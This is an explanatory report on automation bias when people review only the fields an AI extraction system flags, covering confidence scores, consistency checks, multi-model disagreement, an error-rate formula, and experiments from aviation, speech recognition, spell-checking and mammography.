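# Automation bias when human reviewers see only the items an AI extraction system flags

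## How exception-only review works

In exception-only review, people check only the items that an AI extraction system flags for human review, and the rest pass unchecked. These systems now do much of the work of copying information from documents such as invoices, insurance claims and application forms into databases. For example, a model reads a scanned invoice, finds the supplier's name, the date and the amount due, and writes each into its own field. The model sometimes gets a field wrong, and a person who checked every field would catch many of those mistakes. But checking everything would also use up much of the labour the organisation hoped to save, so exception-only review is a common compromise.

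Exception-only review works only if the system flags the items that are wrong and reviewers judge those items well. Reviewers may trust the system too much on both counts. One form of this excessive trust is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or the absence of a flag, instead of checking for oneself. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and noted that research on the problem in modern AI workplaces remains limited. Much of the older evidence comes from cockpits and hospitals, and few experiments test exception-only review of extracted data.

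### One invoice

An invoice lists two items at €400 and €600, €50 for delivery, a €30 discount, €204 in tax and a total of €1,224. Invoice capture, a commercial system that feeds Microsoft's accounting software, could process it. According to Microsoft's *Invoice capture solution configuration groups*, a recognition model returns each field's value with a confidence score from 0 to 100. An administrator has already set the thresholds below which the system flags a field and decided how severe a message each low score should produce.

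A separate Microsoft setting determines whether clerks review every invoice, only invoices with an error or a warning, or only invoices with an error. Under the third option, an invoice without errors goes straight into the accounting system, even if a low score on its delivery charge has produced a warning. An invoice with an error waits in a queue until a clerk opens it, compares the extracted data with the original, corrects what is wrong and completes the review. Microsoft's *Invoice capture solution workspace* then lists it as "verified" and ready for transfer. Microsoft calls the share of invoices that no person handles the "touchless rate", and its documentation repeatedly describes settings by their effect on that rate.

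Other large providers offer the same kind of review, but the unit sent to reviewers varies. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, tells customers to set a confidence threshold, accept each value above it automatically and send the other values to people. A review service that Google Cloud withdrew in January 2025 sent a whole page to a reviewer if even one field fell below its threshold. Microsoft (2026) adds the option of using a score to trigger extra automatic validation. The providers' documentation shows what they sell and how customers can configure it, but it is not evidence of how many errors get through.

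### Where flags come from

A confidence score is the model's estimate of the probability that a value is correct. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* explains that a prediction scored at 0.95 is likely correct 19 times out of 20, so even if the scores are accurate, a field that just clears a threshold of 0.95 has a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong. Microsoft's promotional material promises customers that they will "know exactly when to trust the output", but a probability can't guarantee that. Some fields get no score, and an empty field can get a high score if it was mostly empty in the training documents. A low score doesn't always mean there is a mistake. Microsoft attributes low scores on invoices mainly to having too few sample invoices in training and says that the captured text is usually accurate, though it gives no measurement.

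The customer sets the threshold based on how serious a mistake would be. Microsoft gives the example of sending an invoice to manual review when the score for its total is below 0.80, and suggests a lower threshold for a comments field than for a contract's end date. AWS also says the best threshold depends on the application.

Consistency rules produce flags in another way, by testing whether the extracted values fit together. For the invoice total, Microsoft's *Configure the Invoice capture solution* gives this rule:

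total = sum of line amounts + sum of charges − discount + tax

The sample invoice passes, since 400 + 600 + 50 − 30 + 204 = 1,224. If the model misreads the total as 1,724, the two sides differ by 500 and the rule fails, even if the misread total has a high confidence score. The clerk can't tell from the failure which value is wrong. The same gap of 500 would appear if the total were right and the model had read the €600 line as €100, so the clerk has to check all the numbers in the sum. A rule covers only the fields it uses, so this one can't catch an error in the invoice date or the supplier's bank account. Microsoft's software also skips the check when the extracted data contain no invoice lines or when the lines add up to zero. If the model misses every line, only another check can catch a wrong total.

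A system can also have two models extract the same field and flag it for human review if their answers differ. This method needs no score or arithmetic relation, so it can cover a name or an address. It misses an error when both models give the same wrong answer. Microsoft says its Content Understanding service uses several models to "cross-validate" information, but it presents this as a way to improve accuracy and does not describe disagreement as a trigger for human review.

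### The four outcomes

Whatever produces the flags, each extracted item ends up in one of four positions.

| | The system flags it | The system does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| The value is wrong | A reviewer has the chance to correct it | The error enters the database (an unflagged error) |
| The value is right | A reviewer spends time on it, and may change it by mistake | The correct value enters the database at no human cost |

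Two rates measure how well the system separates wrong items from correct ones. Flag recall is the share of wrong items that the system flags, and the false flag rate is the share of correct items that it flags. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 fields, 30 are wrong, and the system flags 21 of the wrong fields and 97 of the 970 correct ones. Flag recall is then 70% and the false flag rate is 10%. The reviewer receives 118 fields, more than four in five of which are correct. The other nine errors enter the database unreviewed, however carefully the reviewer checks the flagged fields.

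Raising the threshold flags more items. This can increase flag recall, but it also adds correct items to the queue, and the people who pay for the reviewing see that cost every day. They don't see the nine errors as readily, and may learn of them only when a supplier complains. The number of errors that remain also depends on the reviewer's catch rate, which is the share of wrong flagged items that the reviewer corrects.

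### Automation bias and its two errors

The terms for reviewers' errors come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) traces the standard definition of automation bias to a 1998 study of airline pilots by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described errors arising from "the use of automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". An automated cue can be an alarm, a recommendation, or the absence of either.

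Automation bias can lead to omission errors and commission errors. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong output without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. In invoice review, a clerk who overlooks a wrong date because the system did not flag it makes an omission error, and a clerk who approves a wrong total because the system proposed it makes a commission error.

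Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both in a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Each student faced 100 of these events over eight trials. Half the students had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the other instruments were always accurate.

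The aid gave no alert for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events (about 41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (about 65%), and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain the result well. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) connected the findings with older research on social loafing, the tendency of people to try less hard when they share a task.

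The published abstract's claim that students without the aid outperformed those with it holds for the six unannounced events but not for all 100 events, where the aided group averaged 88.67 correct responses and the unaided group 83.68. The aid therefore did more good than harm, though it created errors that hardly occurred without it. The percentages should not be applied to document review, because the students also had a joystick task that demanded constant attention, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody reacted, whereas an invoice doesn't change while someone reviews it.

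### Compliance, reliance and complacency

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a flag, from reliance, which is taking the absence of a flag to mean that all is well. Neither is a fault in itself, but undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors, according to Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*

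Extraction complicates that pairing because a flagged field usually gives the reviewer two signals. The flag is a reason to doubt the value, but the value is also the AI's proposed answer, ready to accept. A clerk who approves a wrong total has followed the proposed value and given the flag too little weight, while one who changes a correct total, assuming it must have been flagged for a reason, has given the flag too much. Both are commission errors in the broad sense of following the machine, but a remedy for one could easily make the other worse.

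Complacency is the most disputed term of the group. In its most precise use, it means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the consequences of its errors warrant. Diagnosing it, or deciding whether leaving unflagged items unchecked is a fault at all, therefore requires first knowing how much checking was warranted. Alberdi and colleagues found no general agreement on what complacency is or how to measure it, and they object that calling operators complacent blames them when the tool's design may be at fault. Usage also varies between papers. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, associate automation bias with wrong advice and complacency with missing advice, so an omission error counts as complacency in their scheme and as automation bias in Skitka's.

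### What the reviewer can see

The design of the review screen strongly affects which of these errors a reviewer can make. Designs fall roughly into three types. A highlight screen shows everything and marks the doubtful parts, a document screen shows the flagged field within the full source document, and a field-only screen shows the flagged field and little else.

Microsoft's invoice viewer is a highlight screen. According to Microsoft, it shows the original invoice beside the extracted data, with warnings where something may need attention. A clerk can check a wrong but unmarked date against the invoice, so one who looks only at the warnings can make an omission error in the full sense of the term. This can happen even if the clerk isn't careless. Alberdi and colleagues studied radiologists reading breast X-rays on which software had marked suspicious areas, and argued that false marks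 take up time and attention that the radiologist would otherwise spend searching the rest of the image. They also suggested that a radiologist may come to want stronger evidence before acting on an unmarked area. Their study found signs of automation bias even among radiologists who said they distrusted the tool. The comparison is limited because an X-ray is much harder to read than a printed date, but in both cases the reviewer sees the whole object with some parts marked.

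Even a screen that highlights flagged fields doesn't show clerks everything. Under the errors-only setting, clerks open only invoices that have errors, so they see an unflagged field only if another field on the same invoice was flagged. Microsoft's viewer also omits the line details for one type of invoice, which relies on lines copied from the purchase order.

With a document screen, the reviewer sees the source page but not the other extracted values. The page helps them check the flagged field and might show, for instance, that the proposed total is really a subtotal. But the reviewer can't tell that the system also stored the wrong date without seeing the stored date. Over-trust here is more likely to mean accepting the location the system selected. AWS supplies the position of each value as a box drawn on the page, and a hurried reviewer may confirm that the characters in the box match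 the proposed value without checking whether the box surrounds the right number.

A screen that shows only the flagged field narrows the reviewer's task the most. Amazon's Augmented AI service framed the work in nearly this way. AWS says the service has reviewers check the form fields whose conditions for review were met. According to AWS's *HumanLoopConfig*, the service entered maintenance mode in July 2026 and has taken no new customers since. AWS's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review* describes a sample system in which reviewers instead work through a document section by section. A reviewer who sees only the flagged field can still approve a wrong proposed value, and has no chance to notice errors in the other fields, so the incidental catch rate (the share of unflagged errors that a reviewer notices anyway) is zero.

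Jovchevski and colleagues argue that automation bias requires contrary evidence within the operator's reach. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction may be biased if the instruments visibly contradict it, but not if nothing does. By that standard, a reviewer whose screen shows only the flagged fields cannot be biased about the others. If anyone trusts the unflagged values too much, it is the manager who set the threshold, or a colleague who later takes a figure from the database and assumes somebody checked it.

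## Which errors pass without a flag

### The errors left after review

The rates from the previous section combine into a formula for the share of all fields that are still wrong after review:

final error rate = e(1 − r)(1 − u) + e·r(1 − c) + (1 − e)·f·d

The term e(1 − r)(1 − u) covers unflagged errors that nobody notices, where e is the share of fields the model gets wrong, r is flag recall and u is the incidental catch rate. The term e·r(1 − c) covers flagged errors that the reviewer misses, where c is the reviewer's catch rate for flagged errors. The term (1 − e)·f·d covers correct values that the reviewer wrongly changes, where f is the false flag rate and d is the share of correct flagged fields that the reviewer changes.

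As an illustration, suppose an organisation extracts 100,000 fields and its model gets 4% of them wrong. The system flags 70% of the wrong fields and 5% of the correct ones. Reviewers see only flagged fields, so u is zero. They correct 90% of the wrong fields they see and introduce errors into 1% of the correct ones.

The model makes 4,000 errors. The system flags 2,800 of them along with 4,800 correct fields, so reviewers check 7,600 fields. They leave 280 of the flagged errors uncorrected and change 48 correct values to wrong ones. They never see the 1,200 unflagged errors. In total, 1,528 errors remain, or about 1.5% of all fields.

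Almost four in five of the remaining errors were never flagged. Reviewers who corrected every wrong field flagged to them and introduced no new errors would still leave 1,200 errors. Better training or more time for reviewers could therefore remove at most 328. Any larger improvement would require a more accurate model, better flags, or human review of unflagged fields.

The organisation could instead raise the threshold so that the system flags more items. Suppose this increases flag recall to 85% but also the false flag rate to 12%.

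| | r = 70%, f = 5% | r = 85%, f = 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors never flagged | 1,200 | 600 |
| Flagged errors that reviewers miss | 280 | 340 |
| Correct values that reviewers spoil | 48 | 115 |
| **Errors remaining** | **1,528** | **1,055** |
| **Fields in the queue** | **7,600** | **14,920** |

The queue nearly doubles, and the 7,320 extra checks remove about 473 errors, or one for every 15 checks, compared with one for every three in the original queue. The share of flagged fields that are wrong falls from 37% to 23%. The formula holds c and d fixed, so it may overestimate the number of errors removed if reviewers pay less attention when they find fewer mistakes.

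Real error rates vary widely with the documents. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* (2025) reported a 5.2% error rate, close to the 4% assumed here. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* reported that GPT-4o was 72.6% accurate on one set of research papers and 96.3% accurate on another. Flag recall is the hardest input to estimate because it depends on errors that nobody has looked for.

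### Confident mistakes

Flagging works only to the extent that wrong values get lower confidence scores than correct ones. Good calibration, which means that scores match how often the values are right, does not guarantee this. In the example, 96% of fields are right, so a model that gave every field a score of 0.96 would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate the wrong fields from the correct ones.

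A large test of this comes from speech recognition, where, as in extraction, a model turns a source into text and scores each item. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, ran 90 three-minute English recordings through nine systems, including Amazon's, Google's and IBM's, and compared every word with a reference transcript. For each transcript, they chose the score threshold that best balanced catching errors against avoiding false flags.

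Across the nine systems, flags caught an average of 36% to 64% of the wrong words, and only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong. A working system would probably do worse, because finding the best threshold requires knowing in advance which words are wrong. The best threshold also differed greatly between products, averaging 0.55 for one and 0.94 for another. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the results are weak because most words score high whether they are right or wrong, so no threshold separates them well.

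They also tested whether such flags help people. Thirty-six native German speakers each corrected three transcripts while the audio played once. One transcript had no highlighting, one had about 4% of its words underlined as doubtful, and one had 13% to 21% underlined. Participants reduced the error rate by 47%, 48% and 45% respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. The pace may explain part of this result, since someone correcting live speech has little time to act on a flag. Participants also saw the whole transcript, so the study did not test exception-only review.

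Work on language models has produced better flags, but they still miss many errors. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate how uncertain the model is about each claim in its answer. Five annotators checked 2,000 claims against outside references and judged 18.6% wrong. Setting aside the 20% of claims with the highest estimated uncertainty reduced the error rate among the rest to 10.5%. This implies a flag recall of about 55% and a false flag rate of about 12%. The more generous setting in the invoice example assumed 85% recall at the same false flag rate.

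Asking the model to rate its own confidence worked much less well. Setting aside 20% of the claims on that basis lowered the error rate only to 16.4%. This flagged about 29% of the errors, while picking claims at random would flag 20%. The add-on's estimates were also well calibrated, with an average gap of about 1.3 percentage points when tested against the benchmark's own labels, but the add-on still left nearly half of the errors unflagged.

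To make those labels, Zhang and colleagues had the model answer each question another 20 times with more randomness, and measured how often the new answers contradicted each claim in the original. An organisation could also use these contradictions directly as flags. Judging from the study's figures, flagging every claim contradicted by at least half of the new answers that addressed it would catch about 61% of the errors, with a false flag rate of 4%.

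However, about a quarter of the wrong claims were contradicted by fewer than one in five of the new answers. The model had mostly repeated the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues call these confident hallucinations and acknowledge that a consistency-based method cannot detect them. Lowering the threshold enough to flag them would also flag many correct claims, because 94% of the claims with so few contradictions were correct.

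Repeating an extraction with the randomness turned down catches even less. Schmidt, Hair and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Use of a Large Language Model for Data Extraction*, had GPT-4 extract facts from 30 research abstracts twice. Every numerical and yes-or-no answer came back unchanged, including the wrong ones, so a system that flagged differences between the two runs would have missed all of those errors. The model dates from 2023 and the sample is small, but any model that consistently misreads a document in the same way will repeat the error when asked again.

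These tests used spoken words, free-text claims and research abstracts. Invoices and forms are more regular, which could make errors easier to detect, so the recall figures may not apply to commercial extraction products. They are still a reason to doubt any claim of high flag recall that isn't backed by measurement.

### Values from the wrong place and values left out

A model can copy a number correctly and still record it as the wrong thing. A company's annual report, for example, usually prints this year's figures beside last year's. If the model takes revenue, costs and profit from last year's column but reads every digit correctly, a score that mainly reflects how legible the digits are will be high. The figures will also pass a consistency rule that revenue minus costs must equal profit, because all three come from the same year. The same can happen when a model copies a figure from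 the row above or records the delivery date as the invoice date.

Another way to look for such errors is to have a separate model compare the output with the source. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested such checkers on 6,461 AI-written texts, including summaries, translations and answers to questions. The checkers had to mark the words that the source did not support. The best one had an overall F1 score of 0.518. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of marks that are right, and a perfect checker scores 1. Subtle errors were difficult for even the most capable model tested.

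Performance also depended heavily on the material. The checker with the best overall score reached 0.865 on question answering from the collection it had trained on, but only 0.354 on biographies from outside that collection. A buyer should therefore look for results on documents like its own. A value from the wrong year may be harder to detect than the errors in this benchmark, because the number appears in the source and only its label is wrong.

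A value that the model omits has no confidence score, so Kuhn and colleagues had to exclude 7,489 omitted words from their analysis. A rough estimate from the nine systems' error rates suggests that these were between a sixth and a fifth of all mistakes. The recall of 36% to 64% covers only the errors that had a score, so recall across all errors was lower.

In document extraction, a rule can sometimes reveal an omission. If the model skips one line of an invoice, the remaining lines no longer add up to the total, and if it leaves a required field empty, the system can flag the gap. These checks don't catch missing optional information. For example, if an invoice offers a discount for paying within ten days and the model misses that sentence, nothing in the extracted data looks incomplete.

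Omissions can also distort the error rate. In the example, e is the share of 100,000 extracted fields that are wrong. That total excludes a missing invoice line unless the organisation also counts fields the model should have filled but did not. An organisation that checks only what the model produced could report a low error rate while losing much information.

### Mistakes that models share

Flagging disagreements between models avoids some of these problems, since a second model may find a line the first missed or choose the right column. Much of the evidence comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers collect the same facts from many published studies. Two people traditionally extract the data independently and settle their differences, so it is natural to test replacing one or both with a language model.

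In *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, researchers had GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus extract 23 variables from reports of cancer trials. In the test set, the two models agreed on 342 of 391 answers (87%), and the agreed answers were 94% accurate on average. Disagreement was a strong sign of error, since GPT-4-turbo was right on 41% of the 49 disputed answers and Claude on 50%.

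Agreement was a weaker sign that everything was right. The answers the models agreed on were 94% accurate, which left about 20 wrong, compared with 25 to 29 wrong answers from each model where they disagreed. If people had checked only the disagreements, flag recall (the share of a model's wrong answers that were flagged) would have been roughly 55% to 60%.

The researchers then showed each model the other's answer and let it revise its own. The models then agreed on 25 of the 49 disputed answers, and 76% of those agreed answers were correct. This shortens the review queue, but it would have removed the flag from about six wrong answers. An organisation that lets models resolve disagreements this way should count such answers as unflagged errors.

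Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they still make many of them on the same fields. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 384 fields from eight papers about repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients. Both models were fully correct on 315 fields, both were wrong on 15, and both gave incomplete answers on 28. The paper's headline result is that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1% of fields, but its own table gives 339 of 384, or 88%.

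If an incomplete answer counts as an error, GPT-5.2 made 56 errors. Gemini's answer was also incomplete in half of those cases, and the researchers counted nearly all of these pairs as agreements. Flagging disagreements would therefore have caught at most about half of GPT-5.2's errors, and fewer if the two models gave the same wrong answer in any of the 15 fields that both got wrong. Most of the errors were omissions of minor details, which suggests that a second model does not reliably supply what the first leaves out.

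Adding more models raises flag recall but also flags more items for review. Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, compared four models on 22 variables from 91 articles about AI in brain imaging. All four gave the same answer on 910 of 1,994 items. These answers matched the experts' wording 85.8% of the time and their meaning 95.3%. When only three models agreed, the majority answer matched the experts' meaning 72.7% of the time.

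Suppose an organisation stored the answers from Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate of the four models when judged by meaning, and sent every item without unanimous agreement to a person. Based on the published figures, flag recall would be about 87%, well above what two models achieved in the other studies. But the false flag rate would be about 48%, and people would have to check more than half of all items. Sanlier and colleagues estimate that a scheme with quick checks for three-to-one splits would cut review effort by 59%. They assumed, without timing anyone, that a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full review.

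The 43 unanimous answers with the wrong meaning are good evidence that the models share errors. Each model was wrong on 17% to 20% of items. If their errors had been unrelated, all four would have been wrong on the same item only about twice in the whole set, and they would rarely have given the same wrong answer. Some articles and variables are presumably hard for every model, and models trained on similar text may also misread them in similar ways. Either explanation limits how much adding another model would help.

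The authors also found that the models agreed with one another more than with the experts, but this evidence is less clear because part of the difference comes from formatting. For example, the experts and the models used different labels to record the type of AI used in an article.

### Why the remaining errors are more systematic

Low scores, failed sum checks and disagreements tend to catch mistakes that vary from one attempt or document to the next. They are less likely to catch a mistake that a model makes the same way every time. Flagging therefore changes the mix of remaining errors as well as their number.

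In resampling data from Zhang and colleagues, the model repeated about 24% of the wrong claims with few contradictions before any flagging. If reviewers had corrected every claim that at least half of the new answers contradicted, the rarely contradicted ones would have made up about 62% of the remaining errors. Some increase is unavoidable because the flag selects inconsistent claims, but disagreement flags also do this in practice.

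In the running example, suppose 3,000 of the 4,000 errors are scattered misreadings, such as a smudged 3 taken for an 8. The other 1,000 come from one supplier's invoices, where the model takes the amount from the wrong column and records €100 too much each time. The system flags 90% of the scattered errors but only 10% of the wrong-column errors, so overall flag recall is still 70%. After review, 570 scattered errors and 910 wrong-column errors remain, along with the 48 errors that reviewers introduced.

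If each scattered error is €100 too high or too low with equal probability, most cancel out. Their typical net effect on the total grows with the square root of their number, so review reduces it from about €5,500 to about €2,400. The wrong-column errors all push the total in the same direction, and review reduces their effect from €100,000 to €91,000. Review has therefore removed 62% of the errors but only 9% of the main distortion in the total. Processing more invoices would not help, because the distortion grows with every new invoice from that supplier.

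The effect on subgroups can be worse. If the supplier accounts for 5,000 of the 100,000 fields, its error rate falls only from 20% to about 18%, while the rate for the other fields falls from 3.2% to about 0.7%. The overall rate of 1.5% is far below the supplier's rate and about twice the rate for the other fields.

These proportions are invented, but measured errors do cluster in certain kinds of data. In the test by Schmidt and colleagues, GPT-4 named the wrong study design in 27% of abstracts but made no errors in identifying whether a study involved animals. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reported that ChatGPT-4o was free of errors on 81.6% of background fields, such as a study's general characteristics, but on only 64.4% of outcome fields. The GPT-4o and o3 system was also inadequate for numerical data, the kind that goes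 into totals.

The errors that pass an agreement check also cluster. Sanlier and colleagues sorted their variables by difficulty in advance. The models' unanimous answers matched the experts' wording 96.6% of the time for simple variables, 73.2% for medium ones and 38.1% for difficult ones, though the last figure comes from only 21 items. The medium group supplied 40% of the unanimous answers and about three-quarters of the mismatches. Many of those mismatches were differences in wording, so the figures overstate how often the models were wrong. The paper does not break down the errors of meaning by difficulty.

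In these studies, errors cluster by type of field. The studies did not test whether errors also cluster by supplier or document layout, but that is a reasonable inference for invoices, since a model that misreads a layout once is likely to misread it again. If they do, an analyst comparing spending across suppliers could mistake an extraction error for a real difference in price, and checking the reviewed invoices more carefully would not reveal the mistake.

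## Whether people over-trust output that is not flagged

On a highlight screen, reviewers can also notice unflagged errors. The incidental catch rate (u in the formula for the final error rate) is how often they do, and it depends on how closely they read the unmarked part.

If people over-trust unflagged output, they correct a smaller share of unflagged errors (u) than they would without flags. Testing this requires a comparison group that works without flags and a separate count of the errors that the flags miss. Many studies have only one of these. Suppose a study with no comparison group finds that reviewers correct 90% of flagged errors and 70% of unflagged ones. They might have corrected 70% of both without flags, in which case the flags helped with flagged errors and did no harm on the others. If a study counts only total corrections, a gain on flagged errors can hide a loss on unflagged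 ones.

### Underlined words in dictated text

*On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008) includes both the comparison and the separate count. Sixteen volunteers at the University of Cambridge each dictated 40 short paragraphs to a speech recogniser. After each paragraph, the recogniser's version replaced the original text, with about one word in twelve wrong. The volunteers had to click on every error as quickly and accurately as they could. The software had the correct text and repaired each error on the click, so the experiment measured only whether people found the mistakes.

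For half the paragraphs, the software underlined doubtful words in red, with a stronger colour for lower confidence. The line was too pale to see on words with a confidence score above 0.9. The other paragraphs had no underlining, but the recogniser still scored every word, so the researchers could tell which errors the software would have underlined. Every volunteer worked under both conditions.

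| Share of errors that volunteers found | No underlining | Underlining |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with low scores (visibly underlined in the second condition) | 81% | 92% |
| Errors with high scores (never visibly underlined) | 82% | 71% |
| All errors | 81% | 84% |

The gain on underlined errors was statistically significant (p = .001), but the small overall gain was not. The fall from 82% to 71% was also not significant (p = .085). Vertanen and Kristensson report this p-value in their results, but in the abstract they write only that people discovered such errors less often. Judging from the published test statistic, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a drop of about 24 percentage points to a rise of about 2.

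The uncertainty is unsurprising because each volunteer encountered only about 13 of these errors per condition. The researchers also separated the two groups of errors only after finding no overall benefit, so the result is more exploratory than confirmatory. They did not report a test comparing the two changes, though such a test would more directly address the idea that underlining moves attention from unmarked words to marked ones.

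The volunteers took slightly longer with underlining (9.7 seconds per paragraph, compared with 9.0), but this difference was not significant either. People who skipped the unmarked text should have finished sooner, but they may have spent the time examining the underlined words.

### When the gains outweigh the losses

If flags help with some errors and hurt with others, their overall effect depends on flag recall:

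change in the share of errors caught = r × (rise in the catch rate for flagged errors) − (1 − r) × (fall in the incidental catch rate)

In the dictation experiment, underlining raised detection of underlined errors by 11 points and lowered detection of the others by 11 points, so it would help overall only if the software underlined more than half the errors. The published rates imply that it underlined about 62%, which would give a gain of 2.6 points, close to the 3 points that Vertanen and Kristensson observed. The nine newer recognisers that Kuhn and colleagues tested flagged an average of 36% to 64% of errors, a range that includes the 50% break-even point.

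In Kuhn and colleagues' correction test, highlighting made no clear difference overall, but at the moderate threshold the odds of a correction were 2.64 times higher for highlighted errors than for the rest. Highlighting may have helped people correct the highlighted errors while making them miss more of the others, but this result doesn't establish that. The researchers did not work out how often people without highlighting corrected the same unhighlighted errors, and a word with a low score may be easier to recognise as wrong even without highlighting.

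At the high threshold, which underlined up to a fifth of the words, highlighting no longer clearly influenced which errors people corrected. Of the 16 participants who left comments, ten found the highlighting irritating and seven said they came to ignore it. Frequent flags may therefore draw less attention away from unmarked text, but only because they guide people less overall.

Suppose the clerks in the invoice example read every field on a highlight screen and find errors at the same rates as the dictation volunteers. The model makes 4,000 errors, and the system flags 70% of them. Without flags, the clerks would miss 748 errors, including 216 of the 1,200 that the system fails to flag. With flags, they would miss 572, including 348 of those 1,200. Flags would therefore reduce the total but increase the number of unflagged errors they miss by more than half. If unflagged errors are also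 more systematic, as the previous section argued, the 572 errors could do more damage than the 748.

Even at the lower rate, the clerks would catch 852 of the unflagged errors, whereas with a field-only screen they would catch none. Over-trust reduces the benefit of showing people the unflagged fields, but in this example a large benefit remains.

### Errors that a spelling checker misses

A word processor's spelling and grammar checker works much like a highlight screen, putting coloured lines under doubtful words. Researchers at a university in the north-eastern United States used Microsoft Word 2003 to test how people treat text that the checker did not mark.

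The researchers asked 65 students to edit a business letter, 37 with Word's checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that Word marked, five that it missed, and five correct passages that it marked as wrong. One of the missed errors was "role-out" for "roll-out", which is hard for a checker to catch because "role" is a real word. They also divided the students into stronger and weaker writers by their university admission test scores.

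With the checker off, the stronger writers found many more of the five errors it missed than the weaker writers. With it on, the stronger writers left about twice as many of these errors uncorrected, and their performance fell to the weaker writers' level. The effects of the checker, writing ability and their interaction were all statistically significant. This supports the claim more directly than the dictation result does, because the groups with and without the checker edited the same letter and only the marks differed. However, the result is based on only five errors.

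The checker could harm the skilled students' performance most because they could find errors without help, and it seems to have stopped them from using that ability. The same could happen to an experienced clerk who knows what a supplier's invoices normally look like.

The researchers blamed misplaced trust and a wish to avoid effort. But Word also put at least ten marks on the letter, half of them false alarms, so the experiment can't separate the effect of trust from that of distraction. The difference matters because a warning that the checker misses errors might reduce trust without making the false alarms less distracting.

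### Cancers that software leaves unmarked

Researchers have run more experiments of this kind in medical imaging, using computer-aided detection software that marks suspicious areas of an X-ray. The marks may contribute to the problem, because a bright outline draws the eye and can cover nearby tissue. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the outline with a text message beside the breast X-ray to see whether people would still depend on the software.

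The four experiments had 152 participants in total, none of them medical experts. Each participant practised until they judged at least 70% of the training images correctly, then judged 300 more images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software warned of cancer on 20 of those 30 images and, wrongly, on 90 of the 270 healthy ones. The ten cancers it missed correspond to errors that an extraction system fails to flag.

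In two experiments, a message appeared only when the software flagged a possible cancer. It read "Cancer Present" in one and "Cancer Likely" in the other. In the other two experiments, every image had a message, so participants also saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

In the four experiments combined, participants missed more of the cancers that came without a warning than of those that came with one. The gap was larger when the wording was definite, and larger still when every image carried a message. Such a gap can therefore appear without an outline that captures the eye. Participants also missed more cancers overall when every image carried a message, which suggests that an explicit all-clear can do more harm than no message. A green tick beside each unflagged field on a review screen would be an all-clear of this kind.

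The "Cancer Likely" experiment without all-clear messages had the opposite result. Participants missed more of the cancers that had a warning than of those that did not, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why.

None of this shows whether people miss more unflagged cancers than they would without the software, because every participant had it. Patterson and Kunar call the gap in detection between flagged and unflagged cancers an over-reliance effect, but useful warnings would create a gap even if people searched the unflagged images as carefully as they would without the software. The researchers recommend adding a condition without messages.

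Some of the gap may also be sensible. About 18% of the images with a warning contained a cancer, compared with 5% of those without one, so it is reasonable to want stronger evidence before reporting a cancer on an image without a warning. Consistent with this, participants were much less willing to answer "cancer" when there was no warning, while their ability to tell cancerous images from healthy ones did not differ reliably on average.

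Patterson and Kunar do cite earlier experiments, by Drew and colleagues and by Kunar and colleagues, that included people working without software. When the software failed to mark a cancer or marked the wrong place, people using it missed the cancer more often than people without it. Testing the claim requires this comparison, and the result agrees with the experiment on Word.

According to *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a missing or misplaced mark could have this effect by shortening the search, so that people never look at the unmarked area, or by changing how they judge something they have already seen. In one of the paper's experiments, participants more often mistook cancers for harmless masses when the software's cue was wrong. The same laboratory has found this in some experiments but not in others.

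Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers overall when they searched the image before seeing the software's marks, with no increase in false alarms. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, US regulations require radiologists to follow a similar order, and radiologists also must not disregard a finding because the software left it unmarked.

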